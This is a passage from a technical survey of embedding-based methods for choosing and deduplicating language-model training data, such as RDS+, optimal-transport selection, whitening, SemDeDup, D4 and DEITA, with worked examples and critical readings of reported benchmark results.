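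There is also a theoretical argument. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of a model trained on a selected set $S$, when the developer has a query set $Q$ and measures the model on a test set $T$:

$$L_T \le W_1(S,Q) + W_1(Q,T) + L_S + \lambda + \varepsilon$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the examples of one set must move to match the other set. $L_S$ is the error that remains on the training examples. $\lambda$ is small if some selection from the pool would give a model that does well on all three sets, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the sets grow. The developer can't change $W_1(Q,T)$, the mismatch between the queries and the real task, after choosing the queries. Choosing examples close to the queries lowers $W_1(S,Q)$ and therefore the bound.

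The strategy can fail when the other terms are large. If the selected examples contradict each other, as Jacket would contradict an example with the correct 30 days, $L_S$ stays high. If the pool has nothing that teaches the task, $\lambda$ is large and no ranking will help. The proof also assumes a bounded, symmetric loss, which the usual training loss of a language model is not. The bound therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

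### How RDS+ ranks a pool

RDS+ is the best-known current version of the idea. It works as follows:

1. Run every query and every candidate through a language model, prompt and response together, cutting each off at 2,048 tokens.
2. Average the hidden states from the last layer, giving later tokens more weight.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each query.
4. Go through the queries in turn, each time adding the closest candidate not yet selected, until the budget is full.

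In an example with $L$ tokens, token $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the embedding $e$ is the weighted sum of the hidden states $h_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}, \qquad e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i$$

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the hidden states are (6,0), (0,3) and (2,2), the embedding is (1,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (2,2). In a long text, the last 29% of the tokens get half the total weight. Since the response comes after the prompt, its share of the weight is usually larger than its share of the tokens.

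Ivison and colleagues tested the alternatives by selecting 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 200,000. RDS+ gave an average score of 46.4. Weighting all tokens equally gave 45.8, and using only the final token's hidden state gave 45.4. Embedding only the response gave 45.1, compared with 43.2 for embedding only the prompt, even though some responses were a single letter. This suggests that RDS+ matches the kind of answer as well as the topic. When the target was school mathematics, it selected extra examples with step-by-step solutions.

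### Sharing the budget among the queries

Comparing thousands of candidates with dozens of query examples produces a large table of cosines, and a picking rule determines which candidates to select from it. The rule in step 4 is called round-robin. The main alternative, which Nayak and colleagues call doubly greedy, scores each candidate by its highest cosine with any query and selects the top scorers.

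Suppose the shop has three queries, about passwords, parcels and refunds, and a budget of three. The cosines below are invented.

| Candidate | Password query | Parcel query | Refund query | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Forgotten password | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Change a password | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Track a parcel | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
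| Late delivery | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Refund for a coat | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Round-robin picks "Reset a password" for the first query, "Track a parcel" for the second and "Refund for a coat" for the third. Doubly greedy picks the three password examples, so the assistant learns nothing about parcels or refunds. The parcel and refund examples are the best available for their queries, but their cosine similarities are lower, perhaps only because people word those requests in more ways.

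Averaging scores can also favor some tasks over others. To build one training set for seven tasks, Ivison and colleagues scored each candidate on each task by its highest cosine with any of that task's queries, then picked top-scoring candidates for each task in turn. When they instead picked the candidates with the highest average score across the seven tasks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Mathematics probably dominated the average, because cosines were higher with its queries than with those for open-ended chat.

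A drawback of round-robin is that it gives every query an equal share of the budget, however poor the query's matches are. With 8 queries and a budget of 10,000, each query contributes 1,250 examples. If the pool held only a dozen examples about refunds, the rest of the refund query's share would be filled with the next most similar examples, which would be about other topics.

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, treat the choice as a problem of optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one place to another at the lowest cost. Each of $M$ queries starts with a mass of $1/M$ and has to distribute it among the candidates. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that query $i$ sends to candidate $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the method minimises

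$$\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,G(\gamma)$$

The first part penalizes sending mass to distant candidates, with $C$ a scaling constant. $G$ penalizes departing from an even spread over the whole pool, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For one natural choice of $G$, each query divides its mass equally among its $K$ nearest candidates, where $K$ grows as $\alpha$ falls. The developer then draws the training set at random, with each candidate's probability equal to the mass it received.

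Repeats distort this rule. If 100 of the $K$ neighbours are copies of one example, its content gets 100 times the mass of any other neighbour. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate how crowded the pool is around each candidate $x$:

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{x'} \max\left(1 - \frac{d(x,x')^2}{h^2},\ 0\right)$$

The sum runs over the whole pool, including $x$ itself, and ignores anything farther than $h$. An isolated example has a density of 1, and each of three identical copies has a density of 3. Each query then divides its mass among its neighbours in proportion to $1/\rho$. If the neighbours are three copies of one answer and one different answer, an even split gives the copies 75% of the mass. Weighting by $1/\rho$ gives each copy a weight of 1/3 and the other answer a weight of 1, so the copies together count as one example and each answer gets 50%.

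Training on the 1% of the pool that this method selected often worked better than training on the whole pool, and the method beat other selection methods by 1.5 points on average. Results also held steady when the researchers repeated 1% of the candidates up to 1,000 times. But the instruction-tuning tests used distances between gradients rather than text embeddings, so they are stronger evidence for the selection rule than for using embeddings.

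Nayak and colleagues add a rule that solves a looser transport problem directly. Each query must send out all its mass, but candidates need not receive equal shares, so irrelevant ones can end up with almost none. The candidates that receive the most mass form the training set. In the controlled comparisons covered in a later section, the doubly greedy rule usually performed worst.

### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

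Earlier studies mostly selected about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, much smaller than those used for popular models. Ivison and colleagues tested nine methods on a full pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random subset of 200,000. They used each method to select 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each selection.

The tasks were exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), reasoning puzzles (BBH), questions in nine languages (TyDiQA), programming (HumanEval), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval), where a language model judges the answers. Among the competing methods, LESS compares gradients, and IFD divides a response's loss given its prompt by its loss without the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

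| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Sentence encoder GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Sentence encoder NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run (too costly) |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random, plain | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ gained 4.1 points from the larger pool, as expected, since a larger pool contains more close matches. Selecting for high perplexity gave worse results with the larger pool, perhaps because it also contains more strange text. The random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, so differences of a point mean little, but RDS+'s lead of 9.4 points over balanced random selection is too large to dismiss.

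Almost two-thirds of that lead came from two tasks. RDS+ scored 33.9 on GSM8K and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while balanced random selection scored 16.5 and 29.0. The AlpacaEval result warrants some caution because scores on it tend to rise when a model trains on text from OpenAI's GPT models, and a selection method can find such text by its style. Without AlpacaEval, RDS+ still leads by at least 5 points, averaging 50.0 compared with 45.0 for plain random selection and 43.2 for balanced random selection.

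AlpacaEval also explains the gap between the two sentence encoders. NV-Embed-v2 was at the top of a leading ranking of embedding models at the time, but it scored 4.8 points lower overall than GTR, which is older and much smaller. On AlpacaEval, GTR's selection led to a score of 43.8 and NV-Embed-v2's to 10.9. On the other six tasks, GTR averaged 46.9 and NV-Embed-v2 averaged 46.7. Choosing an encoder by its ranking would have brought no improvement on those six tasks and far worse results on open-ended requests.

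Most developers want one model for many tasks, so the researchers also used each method to select a single set of 326,000 examples from the large pool. This matches the size of Tülu 2, a mix that people had assembled from the same sources.

| Training data | Average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 35.2 | 45.6 |
| Tülu 2, the human-curated mix | 49.5 | 22.7 | 54.4 |
| Sentence encoder GTR | 48.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
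| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 21.8 | 43.2 |

RDS+ beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mix because of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Without GSM8K, Tülu 2 averages 53.9, RDS+ 53.5 and balanced random selection 51.8. Matching experienced curators automatically would still be useful, but RDS+ had an advantage because its queries came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from unrelated sources, with mixed results (discussed in a later section).

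The lead was smaller with newer data and a newer model. RDS+ selected 939,000 examples from a pool of 4.8 million behind Tülu 3, the successor mix, to train Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 73.3 for the official mix. With AlpacaEval excluded from the average, RDS+ was only half a point ahead of balanced random selection.

### When selection pays for itself

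RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues estimate its cost from two rules of thumb: a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on it. They count 2,048 tokens per example and two rounds of training. For a pool of $P$ examples and a selection of $D$, their formulas give

$$\frac{\text{cost of selection}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{2 \times 2048 \times 2N \times P}{2 \times 2048 \times 6N \times D} = \frac{P}{3D}$$

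| Examples selected from 5.8 million | Selection cost relative to training cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 194 times |
| 326,000 | 5.9 times |
| 1 million | 1.9 times |
| 2.5 million | 0.8 times |

Selection therefore takes as much compute as training on another 1.9 million examples, no matter how many examples are selected. A developer who selects 10,000 examples with RDS+ could have trained on almost two million random ones with the same compute. Random selection performed better for the same total compute when few examples were selected, and RDS+ did better only from about 326,000 examples. At that size, its average score was about the same as that of training on the entire pool (50.9 and 50.8), and with more than a million selected examples it was higher.

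The estimate may be too high, because the formula counts two readings of the pool when one is enough to compute the embeddings. A developer can also store the embeddings and reuse them, so selecting data for the next task takes almost no extra compute. A smaller model can also do the selecting. In a test with a pool of 100,000 examples, the researchers used several models to select data and trained eight others on the results. Selection by a 1.5-billion-parameter model led to an average of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B and 62.4 for Llama 2 70B. The selector therefore doesn't have to be the model that the developer will train, and going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters didn't help.

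Gradient methods take more compute than embedding methods. LESS computes gradients for the whole pool at three points in training, which by the same accounting takes 4.5 times as much compute as RDS+. This difference is a large part of the case for embeddings, even for someone who believes gradients carry better information.

None of this matters much for the shop, because embedding a few thousand support messages takes minutes, and the compute saved by skipping it wouldn't get the shop more relevant data.

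### Redundant embeddings and whitening

Shu and colleagues accept that similarity to queries is a good criterion but argue that ordinary hidden states are a poor way to measure it. They replaced every number in the pool's embeddings with its sign, so that (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) would become (1, −1, 1), and left the query embeddings unchanged. The selected examples were almost the same, and accuracy on GSM8K after training was 87.72% instead of 87.64%. They conclude that the embeddings contain a lot of redundant information. The near-identical selections are better evidence for this than the accuracy figures, which add little because four different encoders all led to accuracies between 87.4% and 87.7% in the same kind of test.

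A related problem is that embeddings from language models tend to point in similar directions. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), an analysis of research papers on transport, the median cosine similarity between two arbitrary papers was 0.833. After the researchers subtracted the average embedding, removed the strongest shared direction and rescaled the rest, the median fell to −0.010. If unrelated texts score 0.83, the useful differences lie in a narrow band at the top of the scale.

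Whitening is a standard correction. It subtracts the mean embedding $\bar{e}$, then rotates and rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. The steps are

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i-\bar{e})^{\top}(e_i-\bar{e}) = U\Lambda U^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{e}_i = (e_i-\bar{e})\,U_\beta\Lambda_\beta^{-1/2}$$

Here the embeddings are row vectors and $C$ is their covariance matrix. The columns of $U$ are the directions of variation, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. Keeping only the $\beta$ directions with the most variance also reduces the vectors to $\beta$ dimensions.

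The four embeddings (12,1), (12,−1), (8,1) and (8,−1) all have pairwise cosines above 0.96. Subtracting their mean, (10,0), leaves (2,1), (2,−1), (−2,1) and (−2,−1). The variance is now 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so whitening halves the first entries and leaves the second unchanged. This gives (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), whose pairwise cosines are all 0 or −1. Real embeddings change less neatly, but whitening substantially lowered the similarity between random pairs in all seven embedding models in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026).

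Selection depends only on the order of the candidates, so lower cosines alone don't improve it. Whitening can change that order, and Shu and colleagues tested whether the new order is better. They computed the whitening transformation from 500,000 embeddings and kept 512 or 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. They also tried a method that takes hidden states from 18 layers of a model, compresses each with a random matrix and joins the results into one vector.

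The pool was the two million examples used to train Ling-mini-2.0, the 16-billion-parameter model introduced earlier. The table gives averages over four benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU, BBH and the programming benchmark MBPP), each from five runs.

| Selection | 3.5% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| 18 layers, compressed and joined | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| Whitened, 512 directions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
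| Whitened, 1,024 directions | 82.97 | 83.16 |
| Whitened, better of the two on each benchmark | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| All two million examples | 83.25 | 83.25 |

Shu and colleagues report the second-to-last row as the result for whitening. That row uses the higher score on each benchmark, chosen after the fact, which tends to inflate the average. With a fixed number of directions, whitening beat random selection by 0.4 to 0.7 points in three cases and lost by 0.55 in the fourth. A developer could also tune the number for each task, but would have to do so without seeing the test scores. Joining several layers looks more dependable, with a gain of about 0.7 points over random selection at both sizes.

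Plain RDS+ did no better than random selection here, although it led in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues. The pools may explain the difference. Ling's data is a balanced mix that its developers had prepared for training, whereas the Tülu 2 pool was unfiltered and 70% of it came from a single source. Training on a random 3.5% of Ling's data already scored within 0.7 points of training on the full set, so any method had little room to improve on random selection. RDS+ also only matched random selection (67.65 and 67.64) when Shu and colleagues chose 40,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 mix, which had also been curated beforehand. The joined layers reached 69.73 there, and taking the longest responses reached 73.62.

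Neither team used test questions as queries, which would have made good scores less meaningful because a method could then select near-copies of the test. Shu and colleagues used the official worked examples or development questions of each benchmark, with 8 for GSM8K, 7 for MBPP, 81 for BBH and 285 for MMLU. Ivison and colleagues did the same where they could. For HumanEval they set aside 16 of the 164 problems as queries and tested on the other 148, and for AlpacaEval they set aside 50 requests. However, the queries have the same format and style as the test questions, so part of the gain may come from learning how to present answers for a benchmark.

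### Specialised fields and long reasoning

Work from late 2026 applies the idea to fields where general data pools contain few useful examples. In *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built a training set for analysing cyberattacks. They had a language model write 50,000 examples from 3,406 entries in public security databases, then filtered the results using a few trusted examples as references. They scored each candidate by adding the highest similarity between its response and any reference response to the highest similarity between the whole example and any whole reference. Both similarities use averaged hidden states from the last layer.

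They treat this sum as a measure of style and task fit only. A separate model checks each response against the security databases, and the final quality score is a weighted average of the two. So the filter ranks candidates by closeness to good examples but doesn't rely on closeness to catch false statements. A final step uses optimal transport on gradients to select from the surviving examples. Tian and colleagues report better results than earlier selection methods on a threat-analysis benchmark, but the gain comes from the whole procedure, so it isn't evidence for the similarity score alone.

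In medicine, law and finance, expert time is often scarce. Ranking with RDS+ needs a response for every candidate, and experts may not have written any yet. *Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of the prompts alone, without a query set. Experts first answer a small random sample of prompts. The researchers train the model on these answers and record the probability it assigns to each correct answer at several points in training. They prefer examples whose average probability is high, meaning that the model can learn them, and whose probability changes during training, meaning that the model has something to learn, but they penalise extreme values of either measure. They then train a small predictor to estimate both measures from a prompt's hidden state, and use its estimates to choose which prompts the experts should answer next.

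The method required expert answers for 20% to 30% of the pool and used 10% to 15% for final training. It had the highest average accuracy among methods with the same budgets. The result supports the claim that hidden states contain information about a training example's value. It also suggests that there are ways to extract that information besides measuring closeness to a target, particularly when everything in the pool is already on topic.

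Long reasoning poses a different difficulty because models working through hard problems can produce tens of thousands of tokens, while RDS+ normally cuts text off at 2,048. For its comparison with RDS+, *DeGMatch* (2026) raises the limit to 32,768 tokens and compares whole solutions with each other. In the longest solutions, the position weights then give half the total weight to roughly the last 9,600 tokens. That may suit a task where the conclusion matters most, but an early mistake would barely affect the embedding, even if the rest of the solution depended on it.

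Other methods learn which examples to select. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) describes TESS, a small network that learns to weight training examples by their effect on a validation set for the target task. After training on 50,000 examples, TESS selected from a pool of 197,000 for mathematics and programming. Llama 2 7B scored on average 1.95 points higher with TESS's selection than with RDS+'s, and 2.55 points higher than with LESS's. RDS+, which uses a fixed cosine score, thus did slightly better than LESS, a gradient method that needs more computation, but worse than TESS's trained score. TESS still starts from a sample of the target task, so its success supports choosing data with a target in mind but weakens the case for using cosine similarity to do it.

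## The view that high similarity marks redundant data

The only problem with Password again is that the pool already contains Password. People who remove near-repeats argue that the second copy teaches the model almost nothing, yet takes as much compute to train on as the first and uses up a place in the selection budget. Repeats also distort the mix, because a request with many rewordings gets more weight in training than an equally useful one that occurs once.

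The best argument for discarding examples that are too similar to others is that mistakes should do little harm, because a similar example stays in the pool. A filter that discards examples for low similarity may lose the only example of its kind. Filtering out redundant examples also requires no query set, labels or ratings.

### SemDeDup

The idea became popular in pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. Developers already removed exact copies and texts that share most of their wording. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, used embeddings to find repeats that those checks miss, such as two sentences that differ only in a few synonyms. Their method has five steps:

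1. Embed every example with a pretrained model.
2. Sort the embeddings into $k$ clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a threshold as semantic duplicates.
5. Keep one example from each group of duplicates, the one least similar to the cluster's centre, and remove the rest.

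Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. One million examples form about 500 billion pairs. If k-means divides them evenly into 1,000 clusters, each cluster has about 500,000 pairs, so comparing examples only within their clusters takes about 500 million comparisons. K-means also compares every example with every cluster centre, which adds a billion comparisons per round. With ten rounds, the total is about 10.5 billion, almost 50 times fewer than comparing every pair.

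Comparing examples only within clusters misses duplicates that fall in different clusters, but this seems to matter little. When Abbas and colleagues reduced an image collection to 40% of its size, a model trained on the remaining images reached 66.56% accuracy with 10,000 clusters and 67.11% with 70,000. Keeping a random duplicate gave the same accuracy as using their rule to choose one.

The collection, LAION-440M, contains 440 million captioned images from the web. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and half of the images had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to another image. The researchers trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on the full collection and on the half that SemDeDup kept.

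| Images kept | Training steps, relative to the full run | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average on 24 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68.74 | 54.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 68.27 | 54.59 |
| 50% | 75% | 69.21 | 55.07 |

Training on half the images took half the time and gave almost the same results, while removing images at random hurt accuracy much more. This is strong evidence that the images removed for high similarity were redundant, but the result may not carry over to text, because few text collections contain 307,000 copies of a single item.

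The gains on text were smaller. Abbas and colleagues used C4, a collection of web pages whose makers had already removed repeated passages of three sentences. SemDeDup found pages built from one template with only a place name changed, and many near-identical advertisements for Nike shoes. A small language model trained on 80% of C4 did as well as one trained on the 96% kept by an earlier method based on shared word sequences. Models that made several passes over the reduced data could match the full collection's results with 10% to 15% less compute.

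NVIDIA's data-curation software still includes the method, with the same steps. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing web text for pretraining, reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with 99.96% duplicates in the worst case. It also criticises fixed thresholds such as 0.95 for discarding too much near the boundary, and uses a weighted vote instead of a hard cut between 0.90 and 1.00.

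SemDeDup removes repeated data and was not meant to find errors. Abbas and colleagues list misleading data as a separate problem that their method doesn't address. Removing repeats can raise the share of noise in the remaining data, as a later section explains.

### D4 and typical documents

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, added a second stage to SemDeDup. They noticed that templated pages form dense clumps in the embedding space, and that k-means wastes clusters on them. D4 therefore runs SemDeDup first, keeping 75% of the documents, then clusters those again and discards the ones closest to the new centres. The discarded documents are typical of their cluster but need not be copies of anything. In its main tests, D4 kept a quarter of the source collection, so the second stage removed two-thirds of what SemDeDup had left.

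The largest test trained models with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With D4's selection, the model needed 20% fewer training steps to match the perplexity of a model trained on random documents, and its final accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2% higher. This saved about 4,300 GPU hours, before subtracting the 888 needed to compute the embeddings. Leaving out the second clustering made the results clearly worse.

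Another experiment tested whether repetition itself is harmful. The researchers trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens each and measured perplexity on a set of instructions and answers, where lower is better. One pass over random text gave 14.19. Two passes over 20 billion random tokens gave 14.37, but two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 gave 13.85. Training twice on well-chosen text therefore worked better than training once on twice as much random text.

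D4 did make perplexity worse on held-out web pages from the same kind of source as the training data. Those pages lie in the dense regions that D4 thins out. Tirumala and colleagues argue that pages so close to the training data are a poor test of generalisation, and their results on other tasks support this. The argument is less convincing for the shop, whose customers mostly ask typical questions. The safety-classifier filter described earlier kept the examples closest to their class average, which are the ones D4 would discard first. A developer who mainly needs good answers to common requests has reason to remove the repeats but skip D4's second stage.

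### The greedy rule in fine-tuning

When people select fine-tuning data, they usually combine a similarity threshold with a quality score:

1. Score every example for quality and sort the pool from best to worst.
2. Select the first example.
3. Go down the list, adding an example only if its highest similarity to any example already selected is below a threshold.
4. Stop when the budget is full.

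If $S$ is the set selected so far and $\tau$ is the threshold, a candidate $x$ gets in when

$$\max_{s \in S} \cos(x,s) < \tau$$

The rule is called greedy because it never reconsiders a choice. It compares each candidate only with the examples already selected, so it doesn't need clusters. Selecting 6,000 examples from 300,000 takes at most 1.8 billion comparisons, and usually far fewer because the rule selects all 6,000 before reaching the end of the list.

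The result depends on the order in which the rule processes the examples. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.93, B and C 0.92, and A and C 0.84, with a threshold of 0.9. If A has the highest quality score, the rule selects A, skips B and selects C. If B has the highest score, it selects B and skips A and C.

The rule comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, whose method is called DEITA. Its quality score multiplies two grades, one for the complexity of the prompt and one for the quality of the response. Two models assign these grades after learning from ChatGPT's rankings. The embeddings are hidden states from LLaMA-1 13B, the model to be trained, and the threshold is 0.9. (The paper calls the compared quantity a distance, but the rule makes sense only if it is a similarity.)

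A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples that DEITA chose from a pool of 300,000 scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples scored 5.84. Most of this lead doesn't depend on the similarity rule, because choosing examples by the complexity grade alone gave a score of 6.27.

Liu and colleagues also tested the similarity rule separately on two pools of data. The stronger pool came from the training data of leading chat models, and the weaker one from older and more repetitive datasets. They first narrowed each pool to examples with similar quality scores, so that quality couldn't explain the differences, and then selected 6,000 examples in three ways. One method used topic and intent tags instead of embeddings, and added an example only if it had a tag that none of the selected examples had.

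| Selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| New tag required | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| Similarity below 0.9 | 6.17 | 4.68 |

The similarity rule scored about 0.35 points higher than random selection on both pools. On the stronger pool, selecting by tags achieved most of this gain without embeddings, so the benefit there came mainly from variety, however it was measured. Embeddings had a clearer advantage on the weaker pool.

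The choice of encoder also mattered. With LLaMA's hidden states, the rule beat the baseline at every threshold tested between 0.8 and 0.9. With E5-Large-V2, a sentence encoder with strong benchmark results, performance fell significantly as the threshold changed.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, the 2026 paper that ranks examples by informativeness, uses the same rule, again with a threshold of 0.9. It measures informativeness by placing a candidate in the prompt as a worked example and testing how much easier the responses to related prompts become for the model. Candidates get extra credit for helping with less similar prompts.

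The experiments compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. A language model judged the answers in pairs. A winning score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and a score of 1.2 means wins exceed losses by 20% of the prompts.

| Data and model | Informativeness only | With the similarity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.155 | 1.215 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral 7B | 1.198 | 1.261 |
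| WizardLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.154 | 1.169 |
| WizardLM, Mistral 7B | 1.239 | 1.308 |

The similarity rule helped in all four settings, by 0.05 on average, but more than three-quarters of the lead over full-data training remained without it. As with DEITA, the rule is a useful addition to a good ranking but can't replace one.

Training on all the data still scored higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. With Alpaca-GPT4 and Llama, the full data scored 48.83 and the selected tenth scored 42.37. Every other selection method in the comparison also scored below the full data on IFEval, which suggests that the gap is due more to the small amount of data than to the similarity rule.

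The claim that mistakes do little harm holds only if similar examples are interchangeable. Suppose the shop's pool also has a correct version of Jacket, identical except that it gives 30 days instead of 90. The two would have almost the same embedding, so the rule would keep only the one with the higher quality score. If the false answer scored higher, the rule would discard the true one as a repeat.

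Removing repeats can also interfere with the label check described earlier, which relies on the labels of many neighbours. Exact copies of a mislabelled message would make its wrong label look correct, so the shop should remove the copies first, then check the labels, and only then remove the rewordings.

### Why larger models may need fewer repeats

Whether two texts are redundant may depend on the model that trains on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* using gradient similarity. If two texts would update a model's parameters in nearly the same way, training on the second adds little.

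In one experiment, researchers altered 1,000 educational web pages while keeping their meaning, for example by translating them into Chinese, French or German, capitalising every other letter, or dropping 5% of the words. They then compared the gradients of each page with those of its altered version. For small models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English page was, because the gradients mostly reflected language and capitalisation. For more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer, and this effect grew during training. A pool that is varied for a small model may therefore be repetitive for a large one.

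Larger models also train on larger collections, which contain more near-repeats. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million web pages with EmbeddingGemma, the encoder described in the introduction, and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million. For each sample, they averaged the pages' similarities to their nearest neighbours and subtracted the result from 1. This gap has to shrink as the sample grows. It followed a simple power law up to about a million pages but shrank much faster than that beyond ten million, even though the collection's makers had already removed near-copies.

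In a collection of 44 million documents written by language models, the departure from the power law came at about a tenth of the size. This may matter for fine-tuning, since models also wrote much of the text in open instruction sets such as SmolTalk. But Kazdan and colleagues didn't measure instruction data, which may cover a quite different range of topics and formats.

They also derive a formula for how much a repetitive dataset is worth. Suppose a model trains on $n$ examples that express $K$ different meanings, all equally common. Let $\rho$ be the average similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning but different wording. The effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally reliable average gradient, is

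$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Suppose the shop generates 10,000 examples that express 2,000 meanings, and $\rho$ is 0.5 for the stronger model. The denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 9,999/2,000, or about 3.5, so the effective sample size is about 2,860. For a weaker model with $\rho$ = 0.1, it would be about 6,670. Adding more rewordings can't raise the effective sample size above about $K/\rho$, which is 4,000 for the stronger model. The formula assumes that texts with different meanings have unrelated gradients, which is at best roughly true when all the texts are about one shop.

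Nobody knows $K$ for a real dataset, but embeddings can provide an estimate. Take a sample of $N$ examples and let $\bar{M}$ be their average similarity to their nearest neighbours. Let $m_0$ be the average for a similar sample without duplicates, and $m_+$ the typical similarity of true duplicates. Then

$$q = \frac{\bar{M}-m_0}{m_+-m_0}, \qquad K \approx \frac{N-1}{-\ln(1-q)}$$

Here $q$ is the estimated share of examples that have a duplicate in the sample. With 10,001 examples, $m_0$ = 0.70, $m_+$ = 1 and $\bar{M}$ = 0.79, $q$ is 0.3 and $K$ is about 28,000. A developer could use this calculation to decide whether a pool is repetitive enough to be worth filtering.

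The training experiments support this theory less directly than the gradient measurements do. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise rewordings, so they used exact repeats, which they call a worst case. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. The estimate of $K$ worked well in these runs. Predictions of the final loss were off by 0.90% on average with the estimate and 0.77% with the true $K$. But $m_+$ is known to be 1 for exact repeats, while a developer working with rewordings would have to measure it on known pairs.

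A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), measured the damage from repetition in terms of compute. In each run, 10% of the training tokens came from a set of documents that the model saw repeatedly. Repeating a medium-sized set a moderate number of times did more damage than repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very often. The 344-million-parameter model did worst at about 100 to 150 repeats, where it was only as good as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. The 34-million-parameter model did worst at about 1,400 repeats, and its worst loss was equivalent to 19% of the compute.

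These results don't transfer easily to fine-tuning, where developers repeat data on purpose. DEITA's models were trained for six passes over their 6,000 examples, and the models in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* for three passes over theirs, so one extra rewording of a password question is unlikely to do harm. The stronger reason to remove it is to make room for a different example when the dataset size is limited.

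### When removing more adds nothing

In domain adaptation, where a model continues pretraining on text from one field, most of the benefit seems to come from removing obvious repeats. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, collected about 21 million web documents on manufacturing. They removed documents with heavily overlapping wording, then ran SemDeDup with a similarity threshold of 0.85. About 4.5 million documents remained.

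Training on this smaller set reached the full set's final result on FabNER, a test of recognising manufacturing terms, in 35% fewer steps. The energy saving was about 33% after subtracting the energy used for deduplication. The final average score over six similar tests hardly changed, rising from 82.45 to 82.63. The experiment didn't separate the effect of SemDeDup from that of the wording check, or compare the result with a random sample of the same size.

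Armingaud and Besançon then tried two refinements. They compared 512-token chunks instead of whole documents, which took more computation and didn't improve results on FabNER. They also applied D4's second stage, discarding the most typical quarter of the remaining documents, and again found no gain. Both tests used only one benchmark and a shortened training run, so a small benefit elsewhere is possible. D4 did improve results on general web text, but its second stage perhaps didn't help here because a set that has already lost 80% of its documents has few dense regions left.

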